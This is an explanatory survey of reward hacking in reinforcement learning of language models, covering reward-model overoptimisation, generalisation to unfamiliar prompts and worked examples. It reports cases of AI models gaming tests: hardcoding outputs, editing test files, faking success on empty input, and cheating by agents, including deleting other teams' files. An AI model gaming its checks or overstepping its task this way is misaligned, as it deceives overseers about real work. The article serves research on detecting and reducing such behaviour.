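# Synthetic prompts and reward hacking in reinforcement learning of language models

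## Reward hacking and the prompts behind a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer rates the result, and the training procedure makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more helpful or more accurate. A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so developers use a program to grade them. That program is often a machine-learning model trained on a limited number of human ratings.

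Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. A grader trained on a narrow range of questions may be easier to exploit. Since language models can now write questions by the thousand, developers can try adding more questions of more kinds. The effect depends on whether they use the new questions to train the language model or the grader, and the two options differ considerably in cost.

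### The training loop

In each training step, the training program draws a prompt, a question or instruction, from a stored collection. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes one or more answers. A judge, which is any learned scorer of answers, gives each answer a number. The program then adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. In the simplest arrangement, the judge stays fixed for the whole run.

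With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift wherever the score leads, including into text that no reader would want. Most recipes therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard objective. In slightly changed notation, training looks for the policy π that maximises

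E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀), with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x).

Here x is a prompt, D is the distribution of prompts, y is the policy's answer, r(x, y) is the judge's score, E denotes an average, and π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, one samples answers from the policy, calculates how many times more probable each is under the policy than under π₀, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and the developers choose λ, which sets the penalty per nat.

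Prompts enter this formula in two places. D, the range of prompts on which the policy is trained, appears explicitly. The reward r depends implicitly on a second set, the prompts used to train the reward model. A developer can therefore widen D enormously without changing r.

### Judges and verifiers

The classic judge is a pairwise reward model. People, or a stronger model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that returns a single number. Its training fits those numbers to the marked comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs:

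probability that answer A beats answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means A should win about 88% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Comparisons on cooking questions therefore constrain the scores on tax questions only as far as the network generalises from one to the other.

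A generative judge is a language model that receives the prompt, the answer and some grading instructions, and writes a verdict. It may need no human comparisons, which makes it easy to apply to new kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues note that the score inherits the grading model's blind spots and language preferences. Some developers also give the judge a reference answer already known to be good, so that it only has to decide whether the policy's answer agrees. This is easier, but it requires a reference answer for every prompt.

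A verifier is a program that runs unit tests (small checks on what a piece of code does) or compares a final number with the known result. It isn't trained, so it has no training prompts and cannot be narrow in the way a reward model can, but it can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues point out that a verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with fabricated working the same mark as a sound derivation.

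### Three sets of prompts

Developing a language model with a reward model involves three sets of prompts, used to train the reward model, train the policy, and test the result. In practice these sets differ, mostly for mundane reasons, though textbook diagrams tend to show them as one pool.

Cost is the main reason the judge's prompts differ from the policy's. Each of the judge's prompts needs at least two answers and a person to compare them, so the judge's set tends to stay small. The policy's prompts need no labels, since the judge supplies the score, and a developer can use as many as the computing budget allows. A team may also collect its comparisons once and reuse the judge for later policies whose users ask about other things. Many developers apply a public reward model to prompts that its makers never considered. Test prompts often come from a third source, such as a benchmark or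 a sample of real users' requests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the assumption underlying these practices, which is that ratings from human labellers in a controlled setting mirror what downstream users want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained judges on up to 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and tested them on 128 others. Testing on separate prompts is good practice and guards against a judge that has merely memorised its examples. But if the test prompts resemble the training prompts, a good result is only weak evidence that the judge can handle unfamiliar types of request.

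An older experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues (2022), which Lambert reproduces, has the same limit. They split one collection of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. Then they trained a policy against one reward model and tracked the policy's score on the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer came with gains on the second. This method detects errors that only one half of the data produces. It would miss any case where both halves produce the same error, including on prompts that neither half contains.

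### Reward hacking in chat and in code

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking using two functions, the judge's score and the true reward, which is how good an answer is by the standard the judge should capture. Reward hacking occurs when training moves the policy towards answers that raise the score but lower the true reward. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, measured the same way. A policy that hacks its reward gets higher scores on new prompts too, but the scores are a flawed measure of how good its answers are.

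*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a 2026 chat example from OpenAI. The company had built a reward model to bring out a "Nerdy" persona, and it scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable answers without them. Policies trained against this reward model talked about goblins. OpenAI then used some of their outputs to fine-tune newer models, and the behavior spread. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but the same process would have reinforced and spread flattery or false confidence just as well.

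For code, Rogero reprints reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model had to make a program pass a set of tests. It worked out that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned, and that one of them supplied an empty input. It planned to have the program report success immediately whenever the input was empty, without doing the work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a benchmark around the two common versions of the trick, which are to write the expected outputs into the program and to edit the test files.

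Such behaviour is still common, but its rate varies widely between models. Gray Swan, a security startup, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to the public in December 2026. It reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), and Gray Swan also counts some oversteps that don't fool a scorer, such as deleting another team's files. A low rate also applies only to the tasks tested. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in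 the first round. All these figures describe finished models using tools. They do not measure how far a chat policy exploits a reward model during training. The evidence on that comes from more artificial experiments.

### The over-optimisation curves

The standard picture of reward hacking comes from an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Observing a policy hack its reward model requires knowing the true reward, and enough human ratings would cost too much, so they used a model in place of human raters. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held out 10% of these for validation. On the rest they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as imperfect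 proxies for the gold model. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged: it writes n answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score. Both produced the same general shape. The judge's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. The stage at which the first still rises and the second falls is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

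best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each judge. Roughly, α gives the early gain and β the rate at which hacking eats it away. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, and reinforcement learning at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger judges had smaller β, so their peaks came later and higher.

For best-of-n, the divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, and d is 2.43. Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic. Then R = 2.43 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 2.43) = 0.76, in units of the gold score's standard deviation. R peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, which takes about 147 answers. By 60,000 answers, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, R has dropped to 0.53, although the judge's score has risen throughout.

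The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a small judge picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model was also a reward model with its own quirks, so the experiment measures departures from its scores, not from human judgement.

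Random error in the judge is not enough to explain why the true reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the judge's score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with equal variance. Then half of every point gained on the judge's scale is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must be at work, and they expect the main cause to be that optimisation moves the answers outside the range on which the judge was trained. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where readers have had enough.

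In these experiments, the reward model and the policy both used the same broad family of instructions, written for OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT model. Over-optimisation still appeared because the answers had become unfamiliar to the reward model, so matching the two sets of prompts cannot be a complete cure. A mismatch adds a second source of unfamiliar input, the prompts themselves.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like stopping the run early. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Lambert writes instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues' finding deserves more weight because they measured the effect directly, although they warn that it may be sensitive to the training settings. Training the reward model on four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially,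 but making four passes over the same comparisons brought no gain over one pass.

They found no simple law for the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They derive that, with M comparisons behind the judge and a limit of K on the policy's divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, letting the policy diverge further therefore brings no additional gain. Where data is the limit, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a tenth. Their tests used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion, and relied on best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers instead of training a policy. For the smallest judges under best-of-n, the formula accounted for 99% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57% for a straight line in M.

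Aouad and colleagues held the number of comparisons per prompt at 300 and enlarged the data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. Their curve therefore also shows what happens as a judge's set of prompts grows, but it cannot separate the effect of adding a new prompt from the effect of adding another comparison on an old one.

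## How reward models err on unfamiliar prompts

If a developer trains the policy on kinds of prompt that the reward model's training data don't include, the reward model's scores for answers to those prompts depend on how it generalises. The comparisons it was trained on constrain this only loosely.

### What the comparisons leave open

Developers train a pairwise reward model by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

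L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ) ].

Here y₊ is the answer the annotator preferred, y₋ is the other one, and the average is over the training comparisons. As introduced earlier, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the probability that an answer with a lead of z wins. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Anything that widens the lead lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

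Many scoring rules achieve the same loss. Adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt does little harm, because it changes neither the loss nor the ranking. Other differences between rules do more harm. Suppose all the comparisons concern recipes, and the preferred answer is always both more accurate and laid out in numbered steps. A rule that rewards accuracy fits these data perfectly, and so does a rule that rewards numbered steps, or any mixture of the two. But these rules would rank answers differently on a question about grief, where numbered steps are a bad idea. More recipe comparisons of the same sort would not help to choose between them.

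What the model does on the grief question depends largely on the network the developers started from. A typical reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Hold h fixed for simplicity. Then one training step on one comparison changes the score of any other prompt and answer by

η (1 − p) (h₊ − h₋) · h′,

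where η is the step size, p is the probability the model already gave to the correct result, and h′ is the representation of the other prompt and answer. The change is large when h′ has much of whatever distinguished the winner from the loser. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses these dynamics and concludes that the structure of the representations largely determines how such a model generalises. They come from the language model's earlier training on general text, so comparisons about recipes can improve the scores of tax advice. But numbered steps have a representation too, and a preference for them can spread to new prompts in the same way.

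### Shared and prompt-specific errors

Some of the resulting mistakes appear on nearly every prompt. The best known is a preference for long answers. It can arise on any subject because, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes, people usually prefer more detailed answers, which are longer.

Other mistakes appear only on certain kinds of prompt. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found one using RewardBench, a widely used test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. In all its maths problems, the correct solution puts the result in a typeset box and the wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the reward models' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A preference for boxed results has no effect on a question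 about grief, because answers to such questions don't contain boxed results.

The two kinds of error differ in degree, since the box error is common to a whole class of maths problems. The distinction still matters for finding errors, because almost any sample of prompts will reveal a preference for length, but to find the box error a tester needs to use maths problems and vary the format separately from the correctness. The distinction also matters for training, because a policy can exploit a prompt-specific error only if its training prompts include the kind that triggers it.

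### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

A reward model can reach a low loss without using the prompt. Suppose its data include the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" preferred to "Rome". The model can satisfy that comparison by scoring "Paris" higher whatever the question. If the same two answers never appear under a question about Italy's capital, the loss does not penalise this shortcut. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that nearly every pair of answers appears with only one prompt, because the number of possible answers vastly exceeds the size of any dataset.

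Researchers tested a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The preferred answer's score lead over the rejected one stayed centred on its original value. With a random prompt, both answers will usually be irrelevant, so under a good reward model the lead should mostly vanish. Some of the lead may be legitimate, since a clear and polite answer deserves some credit for almost any prompt.

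To measure the problem, Mao and colleagues split the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

The prompt-free reward r₂ depends on the answer alone, and the prompt-related reward r₁ is the rest. Because only differences in score matter, they split the lead of one answer over another in the same way. The prompt-free lead is the number c for which

average over x of σ( lead under x − c ) = 1/2.

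The average covers the prompts that could have produced this pair of answers, each weighted by the probability that it did. Subtracting c leaves a lead that favours neither answer on average. The left side falls as c rises, so bisection can find c without training another model.

If two prompts are equally likely, and answer A leads by 3 points under one and by 1 under the other, c is the average lead, 2, and the prompt shifts the lead by only 1 point in either direction. If A instead leads by 3 under one and trails by 3 under the other, c is 0 and the whole lead depends on the prompt.

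Mao and colleagues then built a dataset on which a rule that ignores the prompt would fail. They took comparisons from SHP, a public collection, and copied a random half of them. In each copy, they reversed the preference and added a sentence to the prompt. The sentence asked for the shortest possible response if the longer answer had originally won, and the longest possible response if it had lost. A reward model could fit both the originals and the copies by using the added sentence. But with ordinary training, a model with 1 billion parameters came to favour the answers that people had originally rejected. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% after training on the original data alone.

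Holding back comparisons that already had a large prompt-free lead restored the average to 51.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the same method raised the RewardBench average from 72% to 82%. The split assumes that the reward is the sum of the two parts. Mao and colleagues warn that this may not suit every reward model, so they use the split to choose training examples and do not use r₁ as a score.

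Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found a similar pattern in reasoning tasks. Deleting the problem statement hardly changed the scores, while altering numbers in the solution or disrupting its order changed them a lot. A worked solution often restates much of the problem, which may explain part of the result. But one cannot tell from the solution alone whether it answers the problem that was set.

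### Shifted prompts and shifted answers

An early experiment tested the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers separately. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) used a small reward model whose training data included English summaries ranked by people. The prompt was the text to summarise, and the model had to pick the better of two summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results.

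They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives its choice an 80% chance of being right. To compute the calibration error, they sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its size.

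| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by almost 7. Calibration improved slightly with translated prompts but got clearly worse with translated summaries.

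In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at increasing rates. At first, the reward model's accuracy dropped faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. With heavy scrambling, its confidence fell too, and its calibration became better than on clean text. But a model that guesses between two summaries and reports 50% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, so better calibration does not show that the model judged the scrambled summaries well. LeVine and colleagues also caution that people's original preferences may no longer apply to badly scrambled summaries.

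Unfamiliar prompts can still be harmful, although accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected even when the prompts were completely random words. Without the source text no one can check whether a summary is faithful, so the reward model must have relied mainly on how the summaries read, a weakness that Mao and colleagues later measured. The experiment also changed the language of the prompts but kept the task the same. In practice, new kinds of prompts bring new kinds of answers. A policy that receives tax questions writes tax advice, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar answers to unfamiliar prompts.

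Reward models and their calibration on familiar material have improved since 2023. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error below 3% on a standard benchmark, after fitting two constants on half of it and testing on the other half. But both halves come from the same source, so the figure doesn't measure the error on new kinds of prompts.

Zhou and Li (2026) give current models a more demanding test in *RMGAP*. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in style, such as formality, length or technical level. A model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each making a different answer the right one. In one task, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li also paraphrased every prompt twice to see whether the ranking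 of the answers would hold.

In this design, a judge whose scores did not depend on the prompt would rank the four answers identically every time. It would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best of four exactly a quarter of the time. The best of the 24 judges that Zhou and Li tested got 69.97% of pairs right, and the highest score for picking the best of four was 49.27%. Current judges do use the prompt, but even the best of them still chose the wrong answer about half the time when picking from four.

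The judges often changed their rankings when a prompt was paraphrased, which shows that they were not simply ignoring the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had the best pairwise accuracy but gave the same ranking for all three phrasings only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, matched that accuracy when asked to rank all four answers at once, but was consistent only 16% of the time. The scores therefore respond too little to what the user is asking for, and also change with differences in wording that should not matter.

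Zhou and Li used prompts and answers written by language models, and varied style more than subject matter, so their figures are probably better evidence about requests with unusual requirements than about unfamiliar topics. The largest judges they tested date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Preserving or compressing the representation

Since generalisation depends so much on the hidden representation, some researchers have tried to improve it directly. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from a known problem with fine-tuning. The part of the network that outputs the score begins with random weights, and training it can distort the features that the language model had already learned. They therefore keep the original text-generating output alongside the new one and train both:

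total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest version, the second term trains the network to give high probability to the preferred answers. It keeps the hidden states useful for writing text while they adapt to scoring, and α sets the balance between the two.

Reward models with 2 billion parameters were trained on either 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They were then tested on held-out comparisons from that collection and on two others, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, whose prompts and answers differ from the training data.

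| Reward model | Comparisons | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Regularised | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Regularised | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The standard model does no worse on HHH-Alignment than on familiar data, probably because the tests differ in difficulty, so it is safer to compare models on the same test. With 400,000 training comparisons, regularisation adds about 1 point on familiar data and more than 6 on HHH-Alignment. On both unfamiliar tests, the regularised model trained on a tenth of the data scores higher than the standard model trained on all of it, but it scores slightly lower on the familiar test. A developer who tested these two models only on familiar data would therefore choose the one that does worse on unfamiliar data.

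A reward model that left the language model's features unchanged and trained only the scoring part performed poorly, reaching 63.8% on familiar data and 66.4% on HHH-Alignment.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take the opposite approach and throw information away. Their method, InfoRM, passes each answer through an information bottleneck, a compressed representation S chosen to maximise

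I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

X is the text, Y indicates which answer was preferred, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting the preference, and the second penalises it for retaining anything else about the text. In practice, the network adds random noise to S and is penalised for making S informative, so S should retain a feature such as length only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

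Miao and colleagues trained standard and InfoRM judges on the same comparisons, starting from each of four language models. On held-out comparisons from the same source, the two mostly scored within half a point of each other. On four outside benchmarks, InfoRM did better every time, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. With Llama 2, the standard judge was 73.6% accurate on familiar helpfulness comparisons and InfoRM was 73.7% accurate, while on RewardBench they were 64.9% and 68.7% accurate. This is direct evidence that different scoring rules can fit the same data equally well.

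The bottleneck can also help detect unusual answers. Miao and colleagues recorded where answers from the policy's starting model fall in the compressed representation. During reinforcement learning, they measured how far each new answer lay from the centre of that cluster, allowing for the cluster's spread in every direction. They flagged an answer as an outlier if less than 1% of the starting model's answers would be expected to lie that far out. When policies were trained with standard reward models, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were consistently among the outliers, and they were more common on prompts that test harmlessness than on prompts that test helpfulness. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking.

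GPT-4 checked for a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so it could miss a new form of hacking. Distance measures only how unusual an answer is, so it might also flag a policy that had learned a better way of answering.

### Fixed tests and optimisation

Most of the accuracy figures above come from fixed tests, in which the judge compares answers collected beforehand. During training, the policy's answers change in whatever direction raises the score, so rare errors matter much more. Suppose a judge is reliable except that it gives one answer in a thousand an absurdly high score. A random pair contains such an answer about 0.2% of the time, so the flaw could lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if the policy writes 1,000 answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest, the chance that a flawed answer wins is 1 − 0.999^1000,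 or about 63%. Reinforcement learning can go further and make the flawed answers common.

Accuracy also depends only on which answer scored higher, while reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. Wu and colleagues found that some harmless changes to the text left the rankings mostly intact but changed the scores drastically. Fixed tests are also unreliable for ranking reward models. The most accurate of the seven reward models of the usual scoring type they tested on the original RewardBench lost its lead under 18 of 28 alterations.

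A fixed test can miss large differences between reward models, as Miao and colleagues' results show. With Mistral-7B as the base, the InfoRM reward model was 73.6% accurate on familiar helpfulness comparisons and the standard one 73.7%. But when they trained a policy against each, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answers to helpfulness prompts 75.5% of the time and the other policy's 8.6% of the time; the rest were ties. Yang and colleagues saw the underlying pattern with standard reward models, whose scores rose during reinforcement learning while the gold score began to fall early. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this happened even though the policy and the reward model shared their prompts.

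A better test measures the judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers as they change during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes such a test for problems with known answers. The judge was calibrated on outputs from four other language models and then kept fixed while a small policy trained against it for 100 steps. Over 25,600 of the policy's answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true rate of correct answers. A fixed judge can therefore stay accurate for a while as the answers change, but 100 steps may be too few to show whether that accuracy lasts. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where a judge graded medical answers against written criteria, the true reward on unfamiliar prompts peaked only around step 240 and then declined while the judge's score kept rising.

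## How the range of prompts changes what a policy can exploit

A policy can exploit a prompt-specific error only on prompts that trigger it, and a wider range of training prompts makes those prompts rarer. Making them rarer does not stop an ideal policy under the standard objective from exploiting the error, because its answers to a prompt do not depend on how often that prompt occurs. Real policies fall short of this ideal, so the mix of prompts can affect their answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

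### The best policy for each prompt

Take a single prompt x. The objective introduced earlier, the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, becomes

Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Since r equals λ log e^(r/λ), the score can move inside the logarithm:

−λ Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) ] ).

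The expression in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because over all answers it adds up to some number Z(x) and not to 1. Dividing by Z(x) turns it into one:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective equals λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. This proof follows *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which researchers on language models largely rediscovered.

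The formula is easiest to understand in terms of odds. Suppose adding a stock phrase to an answer raises the judge's score by Δ points. The ideal policy then multiplies the starting model's odds of using the phrase by e^(Δ/λ). With Δ = 1 and λ = 0.2, the odds of a phrase that the starting model uses in 10% of its answers rise from 1:9 to about 16:1, so the phrase ends up in 94% of answers. Adding a constant to every answer's score changes nothing, because Z(x) cancels it.

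The objective for a whole training run is the average of these single-prompt objectives, each weighted by D(x), the frequency of the prompt. A policy that can choose its answers to each prompt separately will maximise every one of them. Multiplying an objective by a positive weight does not change where its maximum is, so if the judge overrates the phrase on gardening questions, the ideal policy uses it there just as often when gardening makes up 1% of the prompts as when it makes up 90%.

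This argument assumes that the developers fix λ. If they instead stop every run at the same average divergence from the starting model, the mix of prompts does matter. New prompts on which all answers score about the same put little pressure on the policy to change, so they add little to the average divergence. The policy can then move further on the original prompts before the average reaches the limit. A comparison at equal divergence could therefore show more exploitation on the original prompts after the developers add new ones.

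### How training on one prompt affects another

The range of prompts affects what a policy can exploit because real training differs from the ideal case, in which a model optimizes its answer to each prompt separately. In practice, the same weights produce every answer, training stops well before the optimum, and users ask questions that no training set contains.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse the role of shared weights in a simplified policy. Each possible answer y has a fixed list of features φ(y), and its probability is proportional to e^(φ(y) · θ), where θ is the list of trainable weights. When training raises the average score in very small steps, the exponent for answer y changes at the rate

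Σ π(z) A(z) φ(z) · φ(y),

summed over all answers z. A(z) is the advantage of z, its score minus the policy's current average score. An answer therefore becomes more likely if it scores well itself, and also if answers with similar features score well.

Shang and colleagues treat a single prompt. With several prompts, the features describe the prompt and the answer together, and the same calculation gives the rate for answer y to prompt x′ as

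Σ D(x) π(z|x) A(x, z) φ(x, z) · φ(x′, y),

now summed over all prompts x and all answers z. Here the frequency D(x) does appear. If answers to different prompts have no features in common, the terms that link them vanish, and a prompt's frequency affects only how fast the policy learns to answer it. If they do have features in common, frequent prompts influence the answers to rare ones, and training also changes the answers to prompts that never occurred. In an actual language model the features shift during training, so the formula is only an approximation.

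### An illustration: the stock phrase

As a hypothetical example, suppose that opening an answer with "Great question!" makes it 0.4 points worse for readers on every topic. The judge correctly deducts 0.4 points for the phrase on most topics but adds 1.0 on gardening questions, a prompt-specific error of 1.4 points.

Consider first a policy that can only use the phrase equally often on all topics. If gardening makes up a share p of the training prompts, the phrase changes the average score by

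1.0p − 0.4(1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.4.

This is positive only if p exceeds 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. When λ is 0.2 and the phrase appears in 10% of the starting model's answers, the optimum is as follows.

| Gardening's share of prompts | Average effect of the phrase on the score | Answers that contain it after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.44 | 50% |
| 29% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | −0.26 | 3% |

Cutting gardening's share from 60% to 10% nearly eliminates the phrase, even on gardening questions, where the judge still rewards it. This is the best case for widening the policy's prompts without changing the judge. It works because the policy cannot tell topics apart and the judge correctly scores responses to the added prompts.

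Language models can easily recognise a gardening question, however. A policy that treats gardening separately will follow the ideal formula there, using the phrase in 94% of gardening answers and 1.5% of others, whatever the mix of prompts. If gardening makes up 10% of the prompts, the phrase appears in 10.8% of answers overall. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would see little change from the original 10% and might conclude that training had not affected the habit.

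Most real policies probably lie between these two cases. We can model one by making the log-odds of the phrase on each topic the sum of a shared weight and a topic-specific weight, which learn at the same speed with no KL penalty. At the start, the log-odds on gardening questions change in proportion to 1.4p − 0.4 through the shared weight and p through the gardening weight, for a total of 2.4p − 0.4. If p, gardening's share of the prompts, is below one sixth, this total is negative, so the phrase at first becomes rarer even on gardening questions, where the judge rewards it.

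The decline is temporary. The phrase disappears faster on the other topics than on gardening, and once it is rare on those topics, training on them does little to discourage it. The gardening prompts then have the stronger effect, and the phrase returns on gardening questions. In this case, a wide range of prompts delayed the exploit but did not prevent it, so a short training run could make the remedy look better than it is.

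Using a broader range of prompts does not reduce the incentive to exploit an error that the judge makes on every topic. Suppose the judge gives long answers an extra 0.3 points on every topic, and readers gain nothing from the length. The average advantage is then 0.3 for any mix of prompts. With λ still at 0.2, a policy that started with 10% long answers ends with 33%. To remove this incentive, the developers have to correct the judge or its scores.

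New prompts can also make reward hacking worse. Suppose gardening makes up 20% of the prompts and the judge is right about the phrase on the other 80%. Using the phrase everywhere then lowers the policy's average score by 0.12 points. If the developers replace a quarter of those other prompts with questions about home repair, where the judge also overrates the phrase by 1.4 points, using it everywhere raises the average score by 0.16 points. A new topic can also introduce a different exploit, such as invented citations that the judge cannot distinguish from real ones. Leaving home repair out of training would remove the direct incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes about it. But this would not make the policy safe on home-repair questions, because its behaviour there would depend on what it had learned from other topics.

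### Selection of broader strategies

The same arithmetic applies to any behaviour that is either present or absent in an answer. If the behaviour appears in a fraction q of answers and those answers score Δ higher on average than the rest, a small increase in its log-odds raises the overall average score at a rate of q(1 − q)Δ. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 50% and about 0.01 when q is 1%, so for the same Δ the pressure on the rarer behaviour is about a twenty-fifth as strong.

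Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in real training runs. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the team tested the framework across reinforcement-learning pipelines. It is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can act on the cause. In the gardening example, it would measure how much each topic pushes the phrase up or down, which can't be worked out from the phrase's overall frequency.

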